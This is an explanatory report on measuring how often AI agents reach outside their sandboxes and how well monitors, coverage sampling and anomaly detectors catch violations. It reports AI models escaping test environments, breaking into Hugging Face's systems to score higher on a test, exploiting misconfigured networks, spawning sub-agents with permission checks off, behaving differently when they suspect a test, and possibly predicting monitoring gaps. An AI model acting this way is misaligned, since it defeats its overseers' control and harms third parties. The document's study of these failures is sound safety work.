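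The four newer models (Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models of the 5.5 series) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made unjustified use of what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, so at most about 8% of their reaches ended in unjustified use. The older models made unjustified use of what they found much more often, in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a separate escape test of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 only 3.1%. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, but suspects that training them to respect boundaries helped.

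Anthropic also varied the instructions and tried three mitigations: stating the rules, providing a tool for reporting weaknesses, and using auto mode, the monitor that checks an agent's actions before they run.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Rate of reaching outside moved by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove wording that gave the agent wide powers over its machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of the places it had looked | Rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
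| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules | Agents were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside |
| Provide a tool for reporting weaknesses | Rate of reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Use auto mode | In replays of unjustified use, it blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96% to 100% of cases |
| Combine all three mitigations | Agents reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios; unjustified use was 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the others |

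The effect of the instructions changes how to interpret the 21% to 32% rates. At least three of the newer models must be among the five whose rates fell by 23 points or more, so in those models the wording of the instructions accounted for most of the reaching outside the sandbox. Much of it may have been an agent following an order to search thoroughly, with no rule on where to stop. Under one of the six rules, the agent could instead stop and say so when the task needed something it did not have.

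The auto mode result reported in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) is probably optimistic. Anthropic used Siren both to tune and to test auto mode, so the monitor may do worse on unfamiliar cases. A replay also can't show whether the agent would have found another route after the block.

Faisal concludes from these results that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't show that, because Anthropic weakened all the walls on purpose. Anthropic says the mitigations are no substitute for configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

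### Suspicion of a test, and real frequency

The newer models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) attributes this caveat to Anthropic itself. The explanation is most plausible for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured agent behaviour.

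But suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the audits that cheema cites, Opus 5.5 scored 36% for evaluation awareness and Mythos 5.1 scored 35%. Yet in Siren, Mythos 5.1 made unjustified use of outside material in 12.7% of scenarios, while Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1.6%. The audits used different scenarios from Siren, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates do not predict how often agents escape in real use. Every scenario includes a weakness and a bait, and a company would need to know how often its own agents meet both before using the rates in a risk estimate. Behaviour may also differ between tests and real work, and not always in the expected direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar production situations,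 and found that all six behaved less safely in the tests.

### Which rate should a developer reduce?

The rate of reaching outside is the easiest of Siren's three rates to track, because it produces the most events. A rate of 21% is about 360 of 1,700 scenarios, while a rate of 0.6% is about ten. An agent that never reaches outside also can't misuse what is there. But a developer who optimises this rate rewards agents that fail to notice weaknesses as much as agents that notice them and hold back. Anthropic asks testers to have the model itself probe a sandbox before an evaluation, and to tell it to stop and report if it gets out. An agent trained to stay away from every boundary would be little help with this probing.

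If a target counts any use of outside material, an agent that installs a necessary library scores the same as one that copies customer records. The target also rewards an agent that reads confidential records without using them, though the company may already consider reading them a breach.

Unjustified use is closest to the underlying risk, so it is the best of the three as a main target for the model. However, a judge has to decide what a reasonable reading of the task allows, and pressure to lower the rate will favour lenient judges and agents that are good at justifying themselves. Developers should avoid dividing unjustified use by the number of reaches. An agent that reaches outside in 25% of scenarios and misuses what it finds in 1% of scenarios has a ratio of 4%. If it starts reaching outside in 50% of scenarios and its misuse stays at 1%, the ratio falls to 2%, although the agent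 is no safer.

Sandbox maintainers should instead aim to repair every weakness that lets an agent out, even if the agent did nothing wrong outside, because another agent may misuse the same weakness.

### A broken sandbox and an open one

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI had placed the models in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with one limited connection to an internal service. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get through that connection and reach the internet, then took information from Hugging Face that helped them score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company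 first saw this mainly as a security problem, and later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

This was an escape by any definition. Anthropic's own incidents that year were not, because a configuration error had left the network open and the models had nothing to break through. Anthropic found the first three in a review of about 141,000 test runs, and saw no deliberate attempt to escape in them. The difference is easy to miss, and Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) to explain that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the researchers had opened the network on purpose, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI found no sandbox escape there either.

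| Incident | State of the network | Escape? | Main repair to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed except for one limited connection, which the models broke through | Yes | Strengthen the sandbox |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Meant to be closed, but left open | No | Check the configuration before each test |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | No | State the permitted scope and stop runs that leave it |

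Models took unauthorised actions on the real internet in all three cases, but a count of escapes would include only the first. Such a count would also miss behaviour that Anthropic found when it searched transcripts of its recent internal tests. In tests that used its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside resources, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

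It is not always clear whether a sandbox was breached or was already open. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that OpenAI's environment was never truly sealed, because it allowed a connection to another service. Many useful agents need such a connection, so operators have to treat each one they permit as part of the boundary and test it for weaknesses.

The OpenAI case also shows why early steps on the ladder deserve attention even though they make poor targets. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began probing for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May. An internal team saw a sign of this in late May but did not act on it. OpenAI responded only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service they were using, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access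 to a research cluster. An alert about probing could have given the company weeks to act before the first escape, if someone had followed it up. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that the system used for evaluations was not monitored by default, so a low count of attempts there would have meant very little.

Anthropic's new classifier checks for unexpected internet access as well as probing and escape attempts, so it can also respond to an open network. Another approach is to place honeytokens, which are decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) reports that these can help detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape. The alarm depends on what the agent touches, so a honeytoken works the same way whether the agent broke out or used access that was already open. It gives no warning if the agent takes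 something else, or recognises the decoy and leaves it alone.

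## Detection rates and false alarms

A honeytoken should rarely raise a false alarm. False alarms are harder to avoid with most monitors, which classify commands and messages that could be either innocent or harmful.

Suppose the invented company's monitor flags 90% of the runs that contain a serious violation and 1% of the harmless runs. In a month, its million runs divide as follows:

| | Violating runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
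|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

**detection rate = flagged violations ÷ all violations = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%**

**false alarm rate = flagged harmless runs ÷ all harmless runs = 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1%**

**precision = flagged violations ÷ all flagged runs = 90 ÷ 10,089 = 0.9%**

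Fewer than 1% of this monitor's alerts identify a real violation. The monitor classifies 99% of all runs correctly, but that is not evidence that it works well, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. With θ, *d* and *f* again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate:

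**precision = *d* × θ ÷ (*d* × θ + *f* × (1 − θ))**

Harmless runs outnumber violating ones by 9,999 to one, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

| Change to the example | Alerts per month | Real violations among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 10,099 | 100 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 8.3% |
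| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| Violations become ten times as common | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |

For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for attackers. Axelsson imagined a small office whose machines wrote a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affected ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer care when the alarm went off.

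Axelsson based that remark on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships, because nobody had run experiments on false alarms in computer security. The studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. If the same holds for people who review agents, low precision reduces the detection rate in practice, because reviewers stop looking carefully even at alerts they have time to read.

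Reviewers often won't have time to read every alert. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 flagged trajectories a week, according to the August 2026 *Risk Report*. At that pace, the invented company would need almost four years to read one month's alerts. If it picked 50 alerts a week at random, it would reach about two of each month's 90 real violations.

Companies therefore put a second filter between the monitor and the reviewers. Anthropic's second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real violations. If the invented company added a filter that reduced false alarms by the same factor and kept half of the real violations, it would have 99 alerts a month, 45 of them real. Reviewers could read all of them, but the whole system would detect only 45% of violations, so quoting the first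 monitor's 90% would overstate the system's detection rate by a factor of two.

### ROC curves and the area under them

Many monitors score each run for how suspicious it looks and raise an alert only when the score passes a threshold. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* points out that scores let the company using a monitor set that threshold to suit its own tolerance for risk, even if another company built the monitor. A lower threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

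A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Two monitors with the same area can perform very differently in practice. For example, monitor A might give 80% of violations higher scores than any harmless run, but score the other 20% no better than chance. Its area would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B might give a tenth of harmless runs higher scores than any violation, and rank every violation above the remaining harmless runs. Its area would also be 0.90. In the invented deployment, monitor A's first 80 alerts would all be real violations, while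 monitor B would raise about 100,000 false alarms before its first real one. The area doesn't reflect this difference because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and the company can tolerate only the lowest.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar gap for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its text. The agent, a small Qwen model, worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, and the probes had to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's hidden instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and chose the threshold beforehand so that at most 5% of safe attempts would trigger a false alarm. The probe that ranked cases best had an area under the curve of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.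 With a 10% limit on false alarms, it detected four.

This result is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, for three reasons. Gao calculated the area over single attempts but the detections over cases of ten attempts, so the two figures don't describe quite the same task. The thresholds were stricter than intended, since this probe raised no false alarms at either setting. The test also had two fewer positive cases than Gao's minimum. In two other tests, on recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, monitors that combined a probe with an analysis of the text had areas of 0.96 and 0.93 and detected 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting. A high area therefore doesn't show whether a monitor is useful, and a buyer should ask for the detection rate at a false alarm rate that the reviewers can handle.

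Choosing the monitor with the largest area can make alerts worse. When Gao trained the refusal monitor to perform well at false alarm rates below 10%, its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory, partly because the test results were already known. A version trained for the 5% setting detected fewer refusals than the original.

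The area also depends on what the labels in the test mean. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) examined DonkeyRail, a public guardrail that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles the messages the agent has retrieved, since the agent may be passing on a malicious instruction. DonkeyRail had an area of 0.998 on its original test set, but the labels there matched the presence of one phrase. Xiao built a new test, labelling a reply harmful if it made two further agents follow the instruction, and the area fell to 0.64. The texts also differed between the two tests, so the change in labels may not explain the whole drop.

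Xiao also proves that a perfect area on a substitute label guarantees nothing about the behaviour itself. Suppose a monitor ranks every labelled run above every unlabelled one, half the runs carry the label, and the behaviour agrees with the label in a share *a* of runs, whatever their scores. Now compare a run that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't. If both agree with their labels, which has probability *a*², the monitor ranks them correctly. If only one agrees, which has probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), the ranking is right half the time. If neither agrees, it is always wrong. The area for the behaviour is therefore

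*a*² + ½ × 2*a*(1 − *a*) = *a*.

If the label and the behaviour agree in 60% of runs, a monitor with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 for detecting the label has an area of only 0.60 for detecting the behaviour.

### Alarms per step and alarms per run

A false alarm rate also needs a unit. A monitor that checks each action separately has a new chance to raise a false alarm at every step. If its false alarm rate per step is *p* and the errors are independent, its rate over a run of *n* steps is

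**false alarm rate per run = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step would flag about 18% of harmless runs that last 200 steps (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The invented deployment averages 50 actions per run, so the same monitor would flag about 4.9% of its harmless runs, or about 49,000 every month. To flag only 1%, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per step.

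Real errors are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly flags one unusual but harmless tool may flag every step that uses it, which concentrates the false alarms in a few runs. Gao notes that without an assumption about independence, the rate per run can lie anywhere between *p* and *n* × *p*. For 200 steps at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 20%. Customers therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many runs the monitor will flag. Testing more steps won't fix this, so the developer has to count flagged runs.

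Detections accumulate too, but over fewer steps. Suppose each violating run contains two bad actions and the monitor independently has a 70% chance of catching each. It then has a 91% chance of catching at least one. The other 48 actions can only add false alarms, so the monitor can flag the right run because of the wrong action. A reviewer who checks only the flagged action might then dismiss the alert.

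The best unit to count is whatever takes up a reviewer's time. If five alerts from one run arrive as a single case, reviewing them takes little more time than reviewing one. If an agent retries a task ten times and a reviewer has to open each attempt, the company should count attempts.

### Time to detection

Time to detection is the delay between a violation and the alert. Even a correct alert can't prevent harm that has already happened. The acceptable delay depends on the violation. An agent at the online shop could send customer records to an outside address in seconds, so only a monitor that checks the action before it runs could prevent that. If the agent wrote a password into a shared file, staff might have hours to change it.

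The company can allow for this by counting only the violations that its monitor flags in time for someone to limit the damage. If 60 of the 90 correct alerts come too late, the timely detection rate is 30%.

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents took months to surface. A letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office (2026) dated the earliest known incident to April 2026 and put the delay at about three months. It also said that Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic (2026) then disclosed a January incident that it had found in August, which raised the longest known delay to about seven months. Any average time to detection similarly makes monitoring look faster than it is, because it leaves out violations that nobody has found yet, and those already have long delays.

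Faster monitoring could have helped, because the runs in these incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. At the time, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The company has since replayed its three main incidents to several monitors:

| Monitor | When it acts | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| New monitors for escape attempts | Before the action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
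| Classifiers that screen released models for hacking | During the session | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode | Before the action | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning | After the run | Missed the Mythos 5 incident |

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic built those monitors in response to the incidents. The last result shows a limit of reading a model's reasoning, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

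The hacking classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests, where the violations happened, because they raise too many false alarms there. The task in such a test is to hack something, so the classifiers can hardly distinguish violations from the assigned work.

### Coverage

A monitor can catch only what it examines. If it examines a random share of runs, then

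**overall detection rate = coverage × detection rate on examined runs**

With a detection rate of 90% and coverage of 25%, the company finds 22.5% of its violations, or 22 to 23 of the 100 each month. A developer who tests the monitor on a prepared set of transcripts will measure the 90% detection rate, because the monitor reads every transcript in the set.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* gives the coverage of the company's after-the-fact monitoring of most internal users. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) sets out the rates, which applied up to mid-July:

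| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response only | 100% |
| Other responses with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
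| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything that the response-only monitor flags. Anthropic leaves some non-coding uses out of this monitoring. The highest rate in the table is 5,000 times the lowest, so a single overall coverage figure would be misleading. It would mostly describe the busiest kind of traffic, which may not be the most dangerous. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

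Low coverage is less of a problem when a violation keeps recurring. At 25% coverage and a 90% detection rate, the company has a 92% chance of catching at least one of ten separate violations, and one catch may be enough to reveal a faulty agent. At 0.2% coverage with the same detection rate, it would take 385 violations to reach a 50% chance. Both figures assume that the agent's violations are no more common in unmonitored traffic. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. thezvi objects to leaving any traffic completely unexamined, and proposes giving every output at least a small random chance of review.

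A coverage figure also needs a unit, such as runs or requests. If a monitor samples 0.2% of runs, each run has a 0.2% chance of being read in full. If it samples 0.2% of individual requests, it has an 86% chance of seeing at least one request from a run of 1,000. But it would see only two on average, without the steps in between, and might not recognise either as part of a violation.

However good a monitor is, it can't catch actions it doesn't cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee, exempt from logging and monitoring, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because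 there is no monitoring record. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

### Thresholds on new runs

Someone who sets a threshold usually runs the monitor on a calibration set of harmless examples and picks a score that few of them exceed. For a strict threshold, that set has to be large. Suppose the company wants a false alarm rate of at most α and sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless runs. The threshold is too low only if all *m* runs happened to score below the level that a share α of harmless runs exceed. This has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability at or below δ, the company needs

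**m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)**

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 59 independent harmless runs. A rate of 1% requires 299, and the one-in-11,000 rate that would make half of the invented company's alerts real requires about 33,000. In one of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, the monitor had an area of 0.87 but only 23 harmless calibration units. That was too few to set a threshold even for a 10% rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

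Even a large calibration set does not guarantee a low false alarm rate when the new runs are of a different kind. In the AgentDojo test, Gao chose thresholds from 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms below 10%. On new cases, the rates were 18.7% and 20%. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been less than 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

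Xiao measured a larger failure with DonkeyRail. At its default threshold, the guardrail caught 11 of 19 harmful replies written by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, but also flagged 70 of 192 harmless ones. Nearly all the false alarms were on tasks where the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template. Xiao then calibrated a stricter threshold for each of two models, using 192 harmless replies per model, and none of these replies raised an alert. On 192 new harmless replies, with new request wordings and new message formats, the results were as follows:

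| Model that wrote the replies | Alerts on calibration replies | Alerts on new harmless replies | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 1 of 19 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.9%) | None to catch |

For gpt-6-luna, the stricter threshold eliminated ten of the eleven detections and still failed to keep false alarms low. Half of the harmless tasks involved copying text, so the rates would probably differ in real email. Xiao changed the wordings and formats together, so can't say which caused the failure. In an earlier experiment, where the new replies used the same wordings as the calibration set, the threshold produced no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies.

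Published rates for a threshold may also be wrong simply because they were estimated. Xiao found that the DonkeyRail code had estimated the rates for 21 classifiers by interpolating between points on the ROC curve, although it could have counted the alerts. For one classifier, the published false alarm rate was 50%, but a direct count gives 1.5%.

A company should therefore recheck its thresholds on fresh harmless runs whenever the model, the tasks or the monitor changes. In the invented deployment, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would be obvious, because it would add about 10,000 alerts a month. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 45% would remove only 45 alerts. The number of false alarms varies by about 100 from month to month by chance, so the total would look normal while the monitor missed more than half of the violations. To detect the fall, the company would have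 to test the monitor on violations it already knew about, such as ones it had planted itself.

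## Anomaly detection rates

Planted violations test a monitor only on misbehaviour that someone has already thought of. Anomaly detection is an attempt to catch misbehaviour that nobody predicted. A company records what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, rather than listing forbidden actions. An alert therefore means that an action was unusual, and is not evidence that the agent broke a rule.

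### Building a baseline

Suppose the online shop wants to watch its coding agent's tool calls and network traffic. It chooses two things to measure in each run, the number of tool calls and the amount of data the agent sends over its permitted connections, and measures them in several thousand past runs. The baseline is the average and standard deviation (a measure of how much runs typically vary) of each, which might be 50 calls with a standard deviation of 15, and 2 MB with a standard deviation of 0.5 MB.

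The shop then scores each new run by its distance from the baseline:

**distance = √[((calls − 50) ÷ 15)² + ((megabytes − 2) ÷ 0.5)²]**

A run with 65 calls and 4 MB is one standard deviation above average on calls and four on data, so its distance is √(1 + 16) = 4.1. The last step is to set a threshold. If the two measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, about 1% of normal runs have a distance above 3.0. With a threshold of 3.0, the detector flags this run.

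The choice of measurements limits what a detector can find. A detector that measures only data volume can't distinguish 2 MB of test results from 2 MB of customer records. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that this limitation matters more for agents than for computer networks, where detectors often work from summary records of traffic. Attacks on agents mostly change the content of tool calls without changing the summary data. Detectors that used only summary data had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.64, while those that read the content reached at least 0.89. Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled attacks, but an anomaly detector that ignored the content would lack the same information.

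### Unusual and harmful are different things

Anomaly detection reduces risk only if harmful activity tends to be unusual. The shop's agent could behave in four ways that test this assumption:

| Case | What the agent does | Anomaly detector | Monitor for named misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual and harmful | Sends 4 MB of customer records to an unknown address | Flags it | Flags it if a rule covers it |
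| Unusual and harmless | Sends 4 MB of product descriptions for translation, a new kind of task | Raises a false alarm | Stays silent |
| Ordinary-looking and harmful | Skips a security check and reports that it passed | Misses it | Flags it if it compares the report with the log |
| Harm already in the baseline | Edits tests so that they pass, as it has for months | Misses it | Flags it if a rule covers it |

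A second check, on whether a change looks harmful, can reduce the false alarms from new tasks. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a defence for agents that use outside tools. The defence compares a baseline period with a recent one and asks an AI model to score the change. The model's instructions state that "changes alone are not malicious" and reserve high scores for behaviour that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects.

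Harm that looks ordinary is harder to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the structure of a run, because it looks like ordinary text and tool use. A monitor told in general terms to look for suspicious behaviour can also miss such harm. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) discuss agents that used a common command, git log, to look up the official solution to a coding test in the project's history. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

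### Three numbers with one name

People use "anomaly detection rate" for at least three numbers, including the share of all runs flagged, the share of unusual runs flagged, and the share of runs with serious violations flagged. Suppose the invented company's detector flags 10,000 of its million monthly runs, or 1%. Careful reviewers would consider 4,000 of the million runs unusual, and the detector flags 3,600 of those, or 90%. Of the 100 runs with a serious violation, 40 are unusual and 60 look ordinary. The detector flags 36 of the unusual ones and none of the others, so it flags 36% of the runs with violations.

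| Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies flagged per day | 10,000 ÷ 30 | About 333 |
| Share of true anomalies flagged | 3,600 ÷ 4,000 | 90% |
| Share of harmful events flagged | 36 ÷ 100 | 36% |

The daily count of flagged anomalies mostly measures workload. It rises when the company gives its agents a new tool and falls when someone raises the threshold. Like the apparent violation rate, it includes false alarms. The detector in *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of real agent runs, flagged 18.2% of cases, though only 14.8% carried an anomaly label.

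How much protection a 90% share of true anomalies offers against harm depends on what the evaluators labelled as anomalous. In *TrajAD* (2026), for example, anomalies are errors in an agent's intermediate steps, and they are detected so that the agent can go back and try again. Only the share of harmful events flagged bears directly on the underlying risk. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the company has to find harmful runs that look normal.

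### Point adjustment

The share of true anomalies flagged also depends on how evaluators score an anomaly that lasts many steps. One alert may be enough, since a person who investigates it can find the rest of the anomaly. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives this as the reason for point adjustment, a convention that credits a detector with the whole anomaly if it flags any step in it.

Point adjustment also rewards guessing. A detector that flags 5% of steps at random has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance of flagging at least one step in a 100-step anomalous stretch. The table shows this detector's expected results on a 10,000-step log with ten such stretches. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1.

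| Scoring | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 69% | 99.4% | 0.81 |

The adjustment turns 50 correct flags into about 994 but leaves the 450 false alarms unchanged. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under this adjustment. Most studies in the field used it at the time, so their high scores were poor evidence of progress.

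Researchers have proposed several replacements. Kim's team suggested adjusting a stretch only if the detector flags at least a set share of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this on artificial data, where random scores had an F1 of about 0.9 with ordinary point adjustment. Requiring a 20% share cut this to 0.28, and a 50% share cut it to 0.18. Other evaluators credit only flags early in the stretch, which suits cases where someone could still stop the harm.

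*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) instead subtracts the score that a random detector would get:

**adjusted score = (score − random score) ÷ (maximum score − random score)**

If a detector scored 0.90 on the log above, its adjusted score would be (0.90 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 0.47.

A detector can score well by luck, even on the newer metrics, if a developer publishes only the best of several attempts. Lyu tested these metrics on 250 series of measurements, counting a random detector as successful if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With one attempt, the random detector succeeded on at most 11% of the series under any of the newer metrics. With the best of 41 attempts, it succeeded on 98% under a metric that gives credit for near misses in time, and on 60% to 64% under metrics based on the ROC curve. It succeeded on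 just 8% under the two main metrics based on precision and recall, because a random detector's precision stays close to the base rate of anomalies. Lyu recommends precision-based metrics, and asks researchers to report either a single attempt or how many they made.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Better scoring doesn't solve the problems that anomaly detection had in network security. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why security teams rarely used it although researchers had studied it extensively. Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as suspicious needs a nearly complete picture of normal activity, and network traffic varies too much to provide one.

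Mistakes are also unusually harmful in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The analyst also needs to know what an anomaly means for the organisation, which a distance score doesn't show. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They added that researchers lacked realistic public data for testing their detectors.

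They still saw a use for machine learning in this job, but advised aiming it at a narrow, well-understood threat and working out why a detector succeeds or fails. Some recent research on AI agents can be read as following this advice.

### Anomaly detection on agents' traces

One response is to narrow the task. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with a fixed workflow, where normal activity is much easier to describe than on an open network. The study simulated two agents, one that directed patients to hospital departments and one that handled company purchases. For each agent, the team generated 1,300 normal traces of tool calls and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces followed a new and malicious sequence, and half followed a familiar sequence that made no sense in context, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

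The detector first learns which tools normally follow which, and which can swap places. An AI model then summarises the conditions for each step, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace must pass checks on both order and meaning. With DeepSeek-V3 as the AI model, the detector caught 96.3% of the abnormal hospital traces with a precision of 96.7%. It caught 148 of the 150 familiar but senseless traces, compared with 113 when DeepSeek-V3 judged them without the baseline. Precision fell to 65.0% when the team removed the part of the baseline that works out the order of the tools.

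The detector also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's own security testers had planted. These are strong results for predictable workflows, but a general coding agent does not follow a fixed order of steps.

The 96.7% precision also depends on a test set in which about half the traces were abnormal. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited this evaluation and ten others. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the studies varied that share. The hospital figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3.3%, so at the invented company's base rate only about 0.3% of alerts would be real.

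Abbasi's team then trained detectors on simulated agent runs and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. The areas under the ROC curve were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. These detectors had the advantage of training on labelled attacks, but on both benchmarks superficial features of the text could separate attacks from normal runs. A monitor that uses an AI model to judge whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set reached 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Its developer had already tested its instructions on AgentDojo, so the score may be optimistic. Still, the comparison supports telling a monitor what counts as harmful rather than letting it learn the quirks of one dataset. False alarms remain a problem, since at a 2% attack rate only 5% to 32% of this monitor's alerts would be real, depending on the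 AI model and the benchmark.

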